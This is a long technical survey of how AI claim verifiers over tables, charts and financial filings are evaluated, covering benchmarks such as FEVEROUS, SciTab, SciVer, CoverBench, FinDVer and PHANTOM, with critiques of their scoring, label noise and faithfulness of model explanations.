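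Models can also make the opposite mistake and cite too much evidence. In *Can AI Validate Science?* (Javaji, Cao and colleagues, 2025), six models extracted claims from 100 AI papers, along with the passages that support them. The best F1 for evidence was 0.47, from GPT-4-Turbo, and all six models had higher recall than precision. This is weak evidence of how well a current model would cite a table, because the models are old, they also had to find the claims, and the researchers chose papers that suit reasoning over text.

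### The label and the evidence together

Aly and colleagues built a stricter rule into FEVEROUS, their test on Wikipedia text and tables. A verifier gets credit for a claim only if its label is right and it has returned at least one complete set of evidence:

$$\text{Score} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{y} = y \text{ and } E \subseteq \hat{E} \text{ for some } E \in \mathbb{E} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

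Here *y* is the correct label and $\hat{y}$ is the verifier's label. $\mathbb{E}$ is the collection of evidence sets that annotators marked, each sufficient by itself for the verdict, and $\hat{E}$ is all the evidence the verifier returned. The *FEVEROUS score* is the average of the per-claim scores. On the sales claim, a verifier that answers "refuted" and returns only the two sales figures scores 0. If it also returns the note, it scores 1, even if it includes ten irrelevant cells.

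The rule deliberately ignores precision. Aly and colleagues expected their annotators to have missed some valid evidence, and scoring precision would have penalized verifiers for finding it. They instead capped the list at 25 table cells and five sentences, which is enough for every claim in their development and test sets. A verifier can still exploit the rule on a table with five rows and five columns by listing every cell. A test built on larger tables needs a higher cap, since confirming that one of 40 business units had the highest margin takes 40 cells.

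The stricter rule lowers scores a lot. In 2018, the best system that Thorne and colleagues built for FEVER, the text-only predecessor of FEVEROUS, gave the right label for 50.91% of claims but the right label with the right evidence for only 31.87%. More than a third of its correct labels therefore came without the evidence the annotators marked. The first FEVEROUS system, from 2021, scored 18%. It retrieved complete evidence for 29% of the test claims and gave the right label for only about 62% of those.

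People probably couldn't get a perfect FEVEROUS score either. When two annotators worked on the same claim, they chose identical evidence 42% of the time, and in another 27% of cases one annotator's evidence was a subset of the other's. If we scored one annotator against the other by the FEVEROUS rule, the evidence would pass in between 42% and 69% of cases. Accepting alternative evidence sets would raise that figure, but a verifier that scores 70% might be as good as a careful person.

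### Locating the error and explaining it

When a claim is false, evaluators can also have the verifier identify which part is wrong. Suppose a claim says that an election had five candidates, two Democrats and three Republicans, but the table shows three Democrats and two Republicans. A verifier that rejects the claim because it miscounts six candidates has labeled the claim correctly but misidentified the error.

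Panda defines a similar task for financial statements, in which the model names the inconsistent figures and the accounting relationship they violate. If net income is $50m on one statement and $52m on another, a reader can see that the two are inconsistent but can't tell which is wrong without a third figure to check them against. A fair answer key would accept either figure, or give the credit for naming the relationship.

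The most demanding test is to have the model explain its verdict in writing and have somebody grade the explanation. This can catch the verifier that subtracted the $14m from the wrong year, even though it named all the right evidence and would have earned full marks under the FEVEROUS rule. It is also the most expensive test, and researchers tend to use it only for wrong verdicts. Zhao and colleagues collected reference explanations for every claim in FinDVer, but they analysed model explanations from only 75 of GPT-4o's failures. An analysis of failures can't find correct verdicts that were reached by faulty reasoning.

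### Cell selection on scientific tables

*Table-Text Alignment* (Ho, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can identify the table cells that decide a claim. The researchers started with the 868 supported and refuted claims in SciTab, which come from computer-science papers. Four of them checked each label and marked the smallest set of cells needed to reach it.

One of the claims says that a method "closely matches the performance of ORACLE with only 0.40% absolute difference". The table gives accuracies for three tasks:

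| Task | The paper's method | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Beer look | 79.53 | 80.29 |
| Beer aroma | 77.94 | 78.11 |
| Beer palate | 75.24 | 75.50 |

The three differences are 0.76, 0.17 and 0.26, and their average is 0.40, so checking the claim requires all six cells. A verifier could also accept the claim because every gap looks small, and it would get the same mark as one that calculated the average.

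The researchers use this claim as an example of unclear wording, because "it" could refer to several methods. They list four other problems: tables damaged in conversion, claims that need context from elsewhere in the paper, claims that only describe what a table contains, and vague adjectives such as "substantial". They also discarded claims for which annotators had marked every cell, or whose tables had missing values. Only 372 claims remained, 195 supported and 177 refuted. Jacovi and colleagues had dropped SciTab from CoverBench because of wrong labels, and the problems listed here are some likely causes.

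To measure how well people agree on the cells, a second annotator marked them for 137 of the claims. Scored against the first annotator's choices, the second annotator's choices had a recall of 89.1%, a precision of 75.2% and a macro-F1 of 78.0.

The models then labelled each claim and listed the cells that decide it by row and column number. The table gives their results when they wrote out their reasoning. The last two columns are calculated from the published breakdown. In those columns, a claim's cells count as found if its F1 was at least 50.

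| Model | Label score | Cell score | Cells found when label was right | Cells found when label was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.4 | 22.6 | 17% | 15% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 67.9 | 17.0 | 6% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.9 | 36.8 | 35% | 40% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 81.5 | 50.8 | 57% | 40% |
| GPT-4o (100 claims) | 88.0 | 34.8 | 34% | 58% |

Every model was much better at labels than at cells, and all of them scored far below the second annotator's 78.0. Qwen 2.5 72B got both the label and the exact cells right for 4.6% of claims, and the other four models never did. Ho and colleagues conclude that the labels don't come from faithful reasoning.

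The last two columns make that conclusion doubtful. If models needed to find the cells to get the label right, they should find them much more often when the label is right. Only Qwen 2.5 72B shows that pattern clearly. For the others, the two rates are about the same, or the rate is higher when the label is wrong. However, GPT-4o had only 12 wrong labels, so its 58% represents seven claims.

A second experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave four models the marked cells along with the full table. The average label score rose from 69.6 to 73.9, but Qwen 2.5 72B's score fell from 83.5 to 81.9. If Qwen had been guessing because it couldn't find the evidence, its score should have risen when it was given the marked cells.

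A simpler explanation is that the models were bad at giving coordinates. In the NeedleInATable study, GPT-4o was much worse at finding cells by row and column number than by their headings. Ho and colleagues labelled the rows in their tables, which should have helped, but a model would still have had to count columns. Asking for the row and column headings instead would be a fairer test. Their result shows that people shouldn't rely on these models to highlight the right cells, but it is weak evidence about how the models reached their verdicts.

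### Splitting the reasoning into skills

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduce *SciAtomicBench* in *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification*. They treat verification as a chain of small operations called atomic skills, including understanding the terms in the claim, analysing the table's structure, doing calculations and judging causes and trends. A model first interprets the claim and plans a series of subgoals. For each subgoal, it picks out the relevant cells, applies a skill and sums up the result. It then combines the results into a verdict.

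For the sales claim, the first subgoal might be to establish what "comparable" requires, the second to correct the 2023 figure, and the third to calculate the rise. A grader who has these subgoals can see that the verifier that got 2.6% went wrong at the second one.

The test set has 2,568 claims about tables from machine learning, materials science, medicine and finance. GPT-4o wrote the true and false claims, and people checked them. The materials science claims are the least varied, with 324 drawn from only 37 tables.

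Zhang and colleagues trained several small models on 350 worked chains, all from machine learning. These are the accuracies for the model they highlight, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and for GPT-4o:

| | SciTab | Machine learning | Materials | Medicine | Finance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, before training | 58.5% | 63.0% | 59.0% | 54.1% | 63.1% |
| The same model, after training | 59.2% | 80.6% | 75.9% | 73.3% | 85.7% |
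| GPT-4o, verdict only | 49.5% | 75.1% | 64.5% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| GPT-4o, with reasoning | 55.1% | 90.3% | 85.8% | 81.5% | 85.7% |

The gains from so few examples are large and extend to fields that were not in the training data. But the abstract's statement that the trained model outperforms GPT-4o with written reasoning is true only on SciTab. On the new benchmark, GPT-4o was ahead in three fields and level in finance.

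The SciTab comparison is doubtful as well. GPT-4o scored 55.1% on all 868 SciTab claims, while Ho and colleagues measured 88.0% on a sample of the 372 they had kept. If its accuracy on all 372 was about 88%, it got only 30% of the other 496 right, which is well below chance. Bad labels alone are unlikely to cause that, so the prompt or the way of reading the answers must have differed between the studies.

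The highlighted model gained 17 to 23 points on claims that GPT-4o wrote but less than one point on SciTab, whose true claims came from researchers' own papers. Part of what it learned may therefore be how GPT-4o phrases true and false claims. Some other models gained 10 points or more on SciTab, so learning GPT-4o's phrasing can't explain all the gains. Testing the trained model without the tables would help show how much it relies on phrasing.

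These scores also measure only whether the label is correct, although the benchmark includes annotated reasoning chains. Zhang and colleagues did assess the chains separately, with three human annotators rating how fine-grained and understandable the steps were and GPT-4o rating their accuracy, coherence and lack of repetition. Zhang and colleagues also read 100 failures from GPT-4o and 100 from the trained model. The trained model made fewer errors that built on an early mistake and fewer from skipped steps, but contradictions were about equally common in both.

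### Claims that need charts as well as tables

*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) added charts to the evidence. The benchmark has 3,000 claims about 1,113 computer-science papers from late 2024. Eighteen specialists, all published in the relevant subfield, wrote true claims and altered them to make false ones. A second specialist labelled each claim again and marked the paragraphs, tables and charts it depends on. The two labels agreed 94.0% of the time.

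SciVer gave the models tables as screenshots. Its inputs are short, averaging about 570 words of text, one chart and half a table, so it tests how well models handle mixed media much more than how well they handle length.

The claims fall into four groups. *Direct* claims need one piece of information and *parallel* claims need several independent ones. In *sequential* claims each step builds on the last, and *analytical* claims also require expert knowledge. These are some of the accuracies on the test set:

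| | Direct | Parallel | Sequential | Analytical | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human experts (40 claims) | 100% | 95% | 90% | 90% | 93.8% |
| o4-mini | 85.0% | 80.6% | 77.6% | 67.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 77.0% | 71.2% | 73.6% | 73.8% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 74.8% | 66.0% | 68.6% | 75.6% | 71.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.8% | 69.2% | 68.2% | 69.2% | 69.4% |

The columns are in order of difficulty for o4-mini. But Mistral Small did best on the analytical claims, which people found among the hardest, and Qwen did about equally well on all four groups. So categories based on how a person would reason about a claim may not capture what makes it hard for a model.

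The prompt may have led models to some right verdicts for the wrong reasons. It told them to treat a claim as incorrect if they found any inconsistency, ambiguity or missing evidence. A model that overlooks the relevant chart and follows this instruction will reject the claim, and many of these rejections will be correct because about half the claims are false. Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, which doesn't show how often models rejected true claims.

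As a diagnostic test, the researchers gave the models only the marked evidence. Accuracy on the 1,000 validation claims rose from 70.2% to 75.3% for Qwen2.5-VL-72B and from 63.8% to 73.3% for GPT-4o-mini. (The paper's text attributes the 75.3% to the best search method, but its table shows that it is the result for the marked evidence.) Search methods that picked five items reached at most 72.9% for Qwen and 67.0% for GPT-4o-mini. Qwen reached 74.4% when the model judged the relevance of each item separately.

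Removing all the irrelevant material eliminated about a sixth of Qwen's errors. Wang and colleagues also read 100 of the model's responses and attributed nearly twice that share of the errors, 32%, to a failure to find the relevant information. The two figures come from different samples, and the first is a net change that could hide some new errors. They may also differ because a model whose explanation never mentions a chart might still have misread that chart if given it alone.

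### When more than one set of evidence is valid

Evidence scoring treats the annotators' list of evidence as the only correct one, but often several lists would be correct. If the commentary in the company's report also says that comparable sales grew by 2.5%, that sentence alone is enough to refute the claim, even though the annotators' list contains only the two figures and the note.

Aly and colleagues dealt with this by letting annotators record up to three evidence sets per claim and by not scoring precision. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) found that the marked evidence was often incomplete, so its organisers annotated any new evidence the competing systems had retrieved and added it to the test set. This is fairer, but the annotation has to be repeated as new systems find other evidence.

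Another option, which avoids comparing lists, is to give a person or a second model only the passages that the verifier cited and ask for a verdict. Any sufficient set of passages will pass, including one that no annotator thought of. However, the result is useful only alongside the answer key. A verifier that accepts the sales claim and cites only the table would pass, because a reader who sees only the table also gets 6.2%.

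Disagreement about evidence can also indicate a problem with the claims. In FEVEROUS, most disagreements about the verdict began with annotators choosing different evidence. Their agreement on verdicts was 0.65 overall but 0.92 where they had chosen identical evidence.

### Whether the explanation is how the model decided

An explanation is *faithful* if it describes how the model reached its verdict. A model can instead settle on a verdict first and then write a plausible justification for it. The water claim that Saha and colleagues worked through may be an example. The division printed there doesn't give the percentage that follows it, so unless that was a typing error, the percentage came from somewhere else.

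Reading an explanation more carefully won't reveal whether it is faithful, but changing the evidence can. Deng and colleagues deleted the sentences that models had cited and found that many verdicts stayed the same. With tables, an evaluator can change a number instead. If the note said $4m instead of $14m, comparable sales would have risen by

$$\frac{412 - 392}{392} \approx 5.1\%$$

and the claim would be true. A verifier that says it relied on the note should now accept the claim. If it still answers "refuted", the note wasn't what decided the verdict.

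This test shows that the verifier used the note, but not that it used the note correctly. The verifier that subtracts the amount from 2024 would also switch its verdict, because its method now gives 5.2%. With $4.5m in the note, the right method gives 4.97% and the wrong one gives 5.03%, so the verdicts would differ. Finding such a value takes some work for each claim, and the evaluator has to guess the mistake in advance.

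How much faithfulness matters depends on how the explanations are used. An auditor who checks every explanation needs it to be valid, with the right figures and sound steps, but may not care how the model came up with it. Someone who reads 50 explanations and then trusts the model with 5,000 more claims also needs the explanations to reflect the reasoning that produced the verdicts. Otherwise, sound explanations in the sample are no reason to expect sound verdicts later.

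### When the grader is a model

People are slow at grading explanations, so researchers often use a model instead. But model graders tend to give scores that are too high, and they can favour their own writing. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison, GPT-4o graded its own reasoning chains against those from the new method, so any bias towards its own writing would have worked against the new method.

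An evaluator can correct for a grader's errors after measuring them on explanations that people have already graded. If the grader passes a share *s* of the sound explanations and a share *f* of the unsound ones, and it passes a share *g* overall, the share that is really sound is

$$t = \frac{g - f}{s - f}$$

Suppose a grader passes 80% of a verifier's explanations overall and 95% of the sound ones. If it passes 40% of the unsound ones, about 73% of all the explanations are sound. If it passes 70% of the unsound ones, only 40% are sound. The estimate depends heavily on how often the grader passes unsound explanations, so most of the human effort should go into those. Unsound explanations that end in the right verdict need the most attention, because a lenient grader is most likely to pass them.

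A program can do part of this checking without a model, by confirming that each number in the explanation appears at the cited place in the table and by redoing the arithmetic. This would catch the misread 398 but not the $14m subtracted from the wrong year, since the number and the arithmetic are both correct.

### What labels alone can say about reasoning

CoverBench scores only the model's verdicts, but it tags each claim with the kinds of difficulty involved: tables, long inputs, calculation, several steps or expert knowledge. A model's score on the claims tagged "calculation" shows how often it gives the right verdict when a claim calls for calculation, but not whether it did the calculation.

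Even that limited interpretation requires caution, because Jacovi and colleagues assigned most of the tags to whole datasets. The claims tagged for expert knowledge come from three sources, and more than four-fifths of these claims are about contracts or medical abstracts without tables. A low score on these claims could mean that a model lacks expertise or that it reads contracts badly.

Labels say more about reasoning when several claims test the same calculation. Here are four claims about comparable sales, with the verdicts of three verifiers from the first table:

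| Claim: comparable sales rose by more than | Finds 2.5% (correct) | Finds 3.5% | Finds 6.2% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | True | True | True |
| 3% | False | True | True |
| 6% | False | False | True |
| 7% | False | False | False |

Only the first verifier gets all four right, which random guessing would do one time in 16. The threshold at which a verifier switches from "true" to "false" also shows roughly what number it calculated, which a single label doesn't. The verifier that found 2.6% would still pass. Catching it would require a threshold between 2.49% and 2.58%, and a reasonable person could attribute a difference that small to rounding.

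## Recent scores and what they predict

The leading models of late 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, seem to have no published scores on CoverBench, FinDVer or ClaimDB. The closest result is from an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, which got 98.2% of pairs right on short scientific tables and figures. The rule that exactly one version in each pair is sound probably helped. The newest scores on long, mixed evidence come from open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and are barely higher than the 2024 scores of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

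### A CoverBench score of 85.8

The highest CoverBench score so far appears to be a macro-F1 of 85.8, reported in *CAAFC* (Eldifrawi, Wang and Trabelsi, 2026). The researchers removed 73 of the 733 claims and had their model judge the rest from web searches, so the score isn't comparable with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 68.9 from 2024.

Their system first has a model split the claim into simple parts and list primary sources that could settle them, such as official records. It then asks Google's AI Mode, which summarises search results with a Gemini model, for dated information about each part. The model labels each part true, false or unverifiable. The claim is false if any part is false, and unverifiable if no part is false but at least one is unverifiable. Later steps write and revise an explanation but don't affect the verdict.

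Splitting a claim can introduce errors. One claim was that the UK government would combine its weekly flu and Covid reports. When Gemma 3 27B, the smallest of the three models tested, split this claim, it added a second part stating that the information itself was combined. According to the evidence, only the reports were combined, so the system labeled the claim false.

These are the CoverBench results:

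| Evidence | Claims | Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CoverBench's own | 733 | Gemma 3 27B | 72.9% | 71.2 |
| CoverBench's own | 660 | Gemma 3 27B | 81% | not given |
| Web search | 660 | Gemma 3 27B | 82.9% | 82.5 |
| Web search | 660 | Llama 3.3 70B | 85.5% | 85.4 |
| Web search | 660 | GPT-OSS-120B | 85.9% | 85.8 |

Only the first row can be fairly compared with the 2024 scores. Its score is 2.3 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, a difference within the margin of error for a test of this size. Still, a model small enough to run on one graphics card matched the best commercial model of two years earlier.

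Gemma's rise from 72.9% to 81% came from deleting claims. It had judged about 534 of the 733 claims correctly, and 534 out of the remaining 660 is 80.9%, so it must have got nearly all the deleted claims wrong. The web-search scores are also higher because the researchers deleted claims that all three models had got wrong. With those claims restored, accuracy would be about 75% for Gemma and 77% for the other two.

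The web-search runs also answer a different question from the one CoverBench asks. One of its claims is that net interest expense rose by 1.0% from 2017 to 2018. The supplied text comes from a cruise company's report and gives $267.8m and $270.4m, which settles the matter:

$$\frac{270.4 - 267.8}{267.8} \approx 1.0\%$$

The claim doesn't name the company, so Google returned figures for the US government's interest payments and a conclusion that nobody could verify the claim without knowing whose expense it was.

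More than a third of CoverBench comes from financial reports and non-disclosure agreements, where a search should often fail like this. "Unverifiable" counts as wrong in a test with two labels, so 86% is surprisingly high. Eldifrawi and colleagues don't explain the score. Google may have found the benchmark or its source datasets, which have been public for years.

The paper also claims that its system outperforms GPT-5.2, but that comparison used conversations, not CoverBench. The published accuracies imply that the system judged 172 of 245 conversations correctly, one more than GPT-5.2.

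### The 73 disputed labels

The 73 deleted claims are those on which all three models agreed with each other and disagreed with the answer key. The key labels 19 of them true and 54 false. Together they make up 10.0% of the test. If the key were wrong every time, a perfect verifier would have an accuracy of

$$\frac{733 - 73}{733} \approx 90.0\%$$

and a macro-F1 of about 90. The wrong labels would be mostly on false claims, affecting 16% of those and 5% of the true ones.

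The agreement among the three models is weaker evidence against the answer key than it first appears. If they made their mistakes independently, they would all be wrong on only about ten claims. But all three read the same Google summary, and one misleading summary can produce three wrong verdicts. Models also tend to share mistakes even when they read the evidence separately.

The answer key and the models can even both be right if they rely on different evidence. One disputed claim describes the footballer Kenzo Nambu as 1.72m tall. CoverBench labels the claim true based on a Wikipedia table, but the models called it false because Google's summary gave his height as 1.73m. Their verdict doesn't show whether the table supports the claim.

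Eldifrawi and colleagues recognise that cleaning the test with the same models it evaluates may be circular, and they had three master's students check 100 disputed claims. The students almost always preferred Google's evidence to the dataset's. But CoverBench supplied only 73 of the 375 claims from which the 100 were drawn, so the sample probably included about 20 CoverBench claims. The students also had instructions to favour recent evidence and to label each claim from whichever evidence they preferred, so they didn't check whether CoverBench's labels fit CoverBench's evidence.

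The count is uncertain too. According to an appendix, all three models contradicted the answer key on 245 CoverBench claims. If so, no model could score above 67% on the full test, but the main results imply scores of 75–77%.

Seo and colleagues provide a better estimate, because their annotators worked with the benchmark's own evidence. In their sample of 265 CoverBench claims, 27 were ambiguous and at least five more had the wrong label. A perfect verifier would be marked wrong on those five and perhaps half of the ambiguous ones, so the highest achievable score is about 93% or a little lower. Without published scores, nobody outside the companies can tell how close current models are to that limit.

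### What a team of models adds

Saha and colleagues tested whether several models working together verify claims better than one. A *planner* writes the steps, an *executor* carries them out and proposes a verdict, and a *checker* approves the result or sends it back. The executor can also request a clearer plan.

The baseline was the same model working alone with written reasoning. One version of the team used a single model for all three roles, and another used a separate 20-billion-parameter GPT model for the checking. SciTab scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and FinDVer scores are accuracy on the private test set with ten retrieved items.

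| Model | SciTab, alone | SciTab, team of one model | SciTab, separate checker | FinDVer, alone | FinDVer, team of one model | FinDVer, separate checker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.58 | 55% | 50% | 65% |
| Llama 8B | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 70% | 61% | 71% |
| Qwen 72B | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 77% | 74% | 72% |
| Qwen 235B | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 74% | 76% | 73% |

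The two small models did worse when they divided the work than when each worked alone, and their results improved only when the larger GPT model joined. The paper doesn't report how well the GPT model did alone, so that model may account for most of the team's performance.

The large models gained little. No team scored above 76% on FinDVer, slightly less than Qwen 72B scored alone and no better than GPT-4o with retrieval in 2024. Better coordination can't recover evidence that the search step missed, and GPT-4o scored 82.4% on the public claims when it had the whole filing.

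On FinDVer, adding the separate checker lowered both Qwen models' scores, partly because it was stricter than they were. It rejected a claim that a company's franchising revenue rose by 40.6% "despite" inflation and intense competition, because the evidence confirmed the increase and the inflation but did not discuss the competition. Saha and colleagues count this as a mistake because they consider the competition only background. A careful auditor might agree with the checker. When a test has no written rule for such details, a stricter verifier can score lower even if it assesses the evidence equally well.

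Teams are also slow. Mistral took 4 minutes to check 300 SciTab claims alone and 110 minutes with the team. Llama's team took 122 minutes and scored 0.65, while Qwen 235B alone took 55 minutes and scored 0.73. The team's advantage is that it needs only about an eighth as much memory as Qwen 235B.

### What rewritten instructions add

Improving a model's instructions costs less than changing the model. *Analyzing LLM Instruction Optimization for Tabular Fact Verification* tested three *optimisers*, programs that have a model rewrite the instruction repeatedly and keep the versions that do best on sample claims. The study gave each optimiser 100 sample claims and tested the resulting instructions on four sets of claims about tables. The tables were all short compared with a filing. The baseline was a one-sentence instruction to verify the claim.

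When models wrote out their reasoning, the MiPROv2 optimiser gave the steadiest gains. It raised accuracy on TabFact's harder claims from 84.5% to 86.9% for Qwen3-32B and from 75.5% to 80.1% for Gemma 3 12B. GPT-4o's accuracy rose by less than a point. Letting Qwen3-32B reason before answering had already raised its accuracy from 64.1% to 84.5%, so that is the better first step when time is limited.

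Optimisation can also lower scores. MiPROv2 reduced Qwen3-8B's score from 83.8% to 75.5% on the same claims when the model could run database queries. Some of the other differences are probably due to chance, since one test set has only 180 claims and another 429, and the study compares dozens of combinations.

The published counts also show how misleading a gain in accuracy can be. An optimiser called SIMBA raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 3.5 points when the model gave its verdict without written reasoning. These percentages are calculated from the verdicts on 8,609 TabFact claims:

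| | Original instruction | Optimised instruction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True claims accepted | 90% | 68% |
| True claims called refuted | 7% | 29% |
| False claims rejected | 38% | 67% |
| Accuracy | 64.1% | 67.6% |

The new instruction mostly made the model more likely to label claims "refuted". The model correctly rejected 1,232 more false claims than before but accepted 929 fewer true ones. This improves accuracy on a test where half of the claims are false, but in a company where 95% of the claims are true, the same change would lower accuracy from about 87% to 68%. With written reasoning, SIMBA changed the balance between the labels much less.

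### Short tables are nearly exhausted

TabFact shows what happens to a test once models become good at it. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *CRAFT*, have a model reason about a claim and about a contrasting version of it, then weigh the two lines of evidence against each other. They compared this with a plain prompt:

| Model | Plain prompt | Best version of their method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 83.4% | 94.1% |
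| Qwen2.5 72B | 85.6% | 93.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 91.8% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 94.7% | 96.7% |

With a plain prompt, GPT-5-mini, a small commercial model, already scores above the 92.1% that people got on a sample in 2019, so any method could add at most 5.3 points. The new method raised the two weakest models by eight points or more and narrowed the gap between the best and worst models from 11 points to 3.

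Some of the remaining errors are probably due to label noise. If 3% of TabFact's labels were wrong, a score of 96.7% would be about as good as a perfect verifier's. Nobody seems to have measured the rate of wrong labels in TabFact's test set recently, so a lead of one or two points at this level could mean that a model reads tables better or that it makes the same mistakes as the annotators. The test set has also been public since 2019, which makes contamination likely.

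A high TabFact score is a poor guide to performance in harder settings. GPT-5-mini scored 82.7% on *ClaimDB*, getting about 17 claims in 100 wrong, compared with 5 on TabFact. However, the tasks differ in their labels and tools as well as their size. TabFact is still useful as a quick check that the prompt, table format and scoring program work. If a modern model scores only 75% on it, there is probably a problem with the setup.

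### Unsupported answers about filings

People often want a verifier to catch *hallucinations*, statements by another model that the source doesn't support. *PHANTOM* (Ji, Seyler and colleagues, 2025) tests this on long financial filings. Each item has a question, a passage from a filing and an answer that is either correct or hallucinated. Human annotators checked a set of the original items. The researchers then added more text from real filings, up to 30,000 tokens, so that the passage fell at the beginning, middle or end. Detection got worse as the text grew longer, but training open models on similar data improved it.

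A Llama model wrote both the correct and the hallucinated answers for the benchmark, although the abstract describes the errors as "real-world hallucinations". *Beyond Binary Detection* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) compared 15,443 pairs and found that hallucinated answers averaged 76.5 words and correct ones 35.0. No hallucinated answer was shorter than 28 words, while half of the correct ones had 25 words or fewer.

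A program could therefore accept every answer under 28 words and reject the rest, without reading the filing or the question. It would catch every hallucination and accept at least half of the correct answers, for an accuracy of at least 75% on the pairs. A detector that scores 75% on PHANTOM may have learned only to reject long answers.

PHANTOM's errors also lack variety. Its creators classify 81.3% of them as misrepresentations of the source, 17.9% as unverifiable and only 0.8% as contradictions. To get a wider range, Chen and colleagues had a model write nine types of error, including changed numbers, dates and names, but the model often failed to produce an error. When they asked for errors in PHANTOM's style, only 66.3% of the answers were hallucinations, so about a third of the labels would have been wrong without a check.

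The researchers' first detector missed 6.8% of the numerical errors but 46.8% of the PHANTOM-style ones. It was generally better at catching small edits to a correct answer than answers that departed further from it, a result they call counterintuitive.

A possible explanation is that the detector had access to the correct answer. The improved version certainly did, because its instructions refer to it. Spotting a swapped number would then be a simple comparison. The detector wouldn't have to find anything in the filing, which would also explain why length made no difference in this study, unlike in PHANTOM.

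The improved detector was 95.6% accurate, up from 80.2% for the first detector, but this score is a poor guide to its accuracy in practice, where the correct answer isn't available. About 89% of the test items were hallucinations, so flagging every answer would have been more accurate than the first detector.

### Reading the whole document quickly

Large models are often too slow or expensive to check every answer a company's chatbot gives. Small classifiers can check an answer in milliseconds, but many accept only about 8,000 tokens, so longer documents are usually cut short. In *Fast and Faithful*, Liu, He and colleagues (2026) extended such a classifier to 32,000 tokens and measured the effect.

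The test has 337 answers about stories, articles and government reports, which average 17,500 tokens. A model wrote the answers and inserted errors into half of them. Given the whole document, the new classifier found 55% of the errors. A version limited to 8,000 tokens truncated 95% of the documents and found 6% of the errors.

Reading the whole document surely helps, but the gap is oddly large. A verifier that can't see the supporting passage should flag more statements, as GPT-4o did on NoCha when it saw only a few excerpts. Here, the classifier flagged almost none of the errors when given the shortened input. Liu and colleagues don't say how they shortened it, but the answer comes after the document, so simply cutting off the end might have removed part of the answer.

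Even with the full document, the classifier missed 45% of the errors, and its recall and F1 imply that fewer than half of its flags were right. One reason may be that the underlying model has trouble using distant text. In another experiment, the researchers hid words that the model could recover only from an earlier part of the text. It recovered them reliably over distances of up to about 2,000 tokens but struggled beyond 4,000. A model like this can accept a 32,000-token report and still fail to connect a sales table with a note ten pages later.

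In return, it is fast, checking 16,000 tokens in about 32 milliseconds. Stopping after 16 of its 22 layers cut this to 24 milliseconds while keeping 97% of its F1 on the validation set. This speed could make it useful for deciding which answers a slower model should check, but its recall is too low for it to be the only check. None of the test's sources was a financial filing, so how well it handles tables is unknown.

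### Constructed errors and real ones

Nearly all the errors in these tests were introduced on purpose. Accidental errors in a model's reports differ in several ways, including how common they are. Liu and colleagues compared constructed training sets with RAGTruth, a dataset in which people marked the errors that models had made in ordinary use. Hallucinations appeared in 89–100% of answers in the constructed sets and 43% in RAGTruth. Training on the constructed sets made the classifier flag too many answers and lowered its F1.

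The mix of labels can also distort test scores. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) warns that when one label dominates, the same model's accuracy and macro-F1 can differ by up to 20 points. For example, Eldifrawi and colleagues tested their system on FACTors, a collection of 5,000 fact-checked claims without long tables. It reached 87.0% accuracy, compared with 84.9% for an earlier model. But after they merged "misleading" and "partially true" into "false", about 93% of the claims were false, so labeling every claim false would have been more accurate than either system.

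Scores on clean evidence can also fail to predict how well a detector handles noisy evidence. In *FinReflectKG -- HalluBench*, Kumar, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026) tested detectors on financial questions, with short structured facts as part of the evidence. The best methods, some using language models as judges and others comparing embeddings, had F1 scores of 0.82 to 0.86. The researchers then added noisy facts and measured the change in the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for perfect verdicts and 0 for guessing. It fell by 44–84% for most methods but only 9% for those based on embeddings.

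Real errors also vary in size and number. A constructed test usually changes only one thing, whereas a model that misreads a table's units may get every figure in a paragraph wrong in the same way. Tests that alter a single number can't show whether such an error is easier to catch, because there are more chances to notice it, or harder, because the figures all agree with one another.

The best predictor of performance in use would be a test on real claims from the same kind of report, written by the same model, but it would require a lot of manual checking. By the usual formula for the margin of error, measuring recall to within 10 points either way takes about 96 real errors. If 5% of claims are wrong, finding that many means checking about 1,900 claims by hand. Collecting errors from a weaker model would take less work, but Zhou and colleagues found that a strong model's errors are harder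 to detect, so the result would probably be too optimistic. The false alarm rate takes much less work to measure because most claims in a real report are sound. Checking a few hundred of them once would give a team a better idea of how many needless warnings to expect than any of the benchmark scores above.
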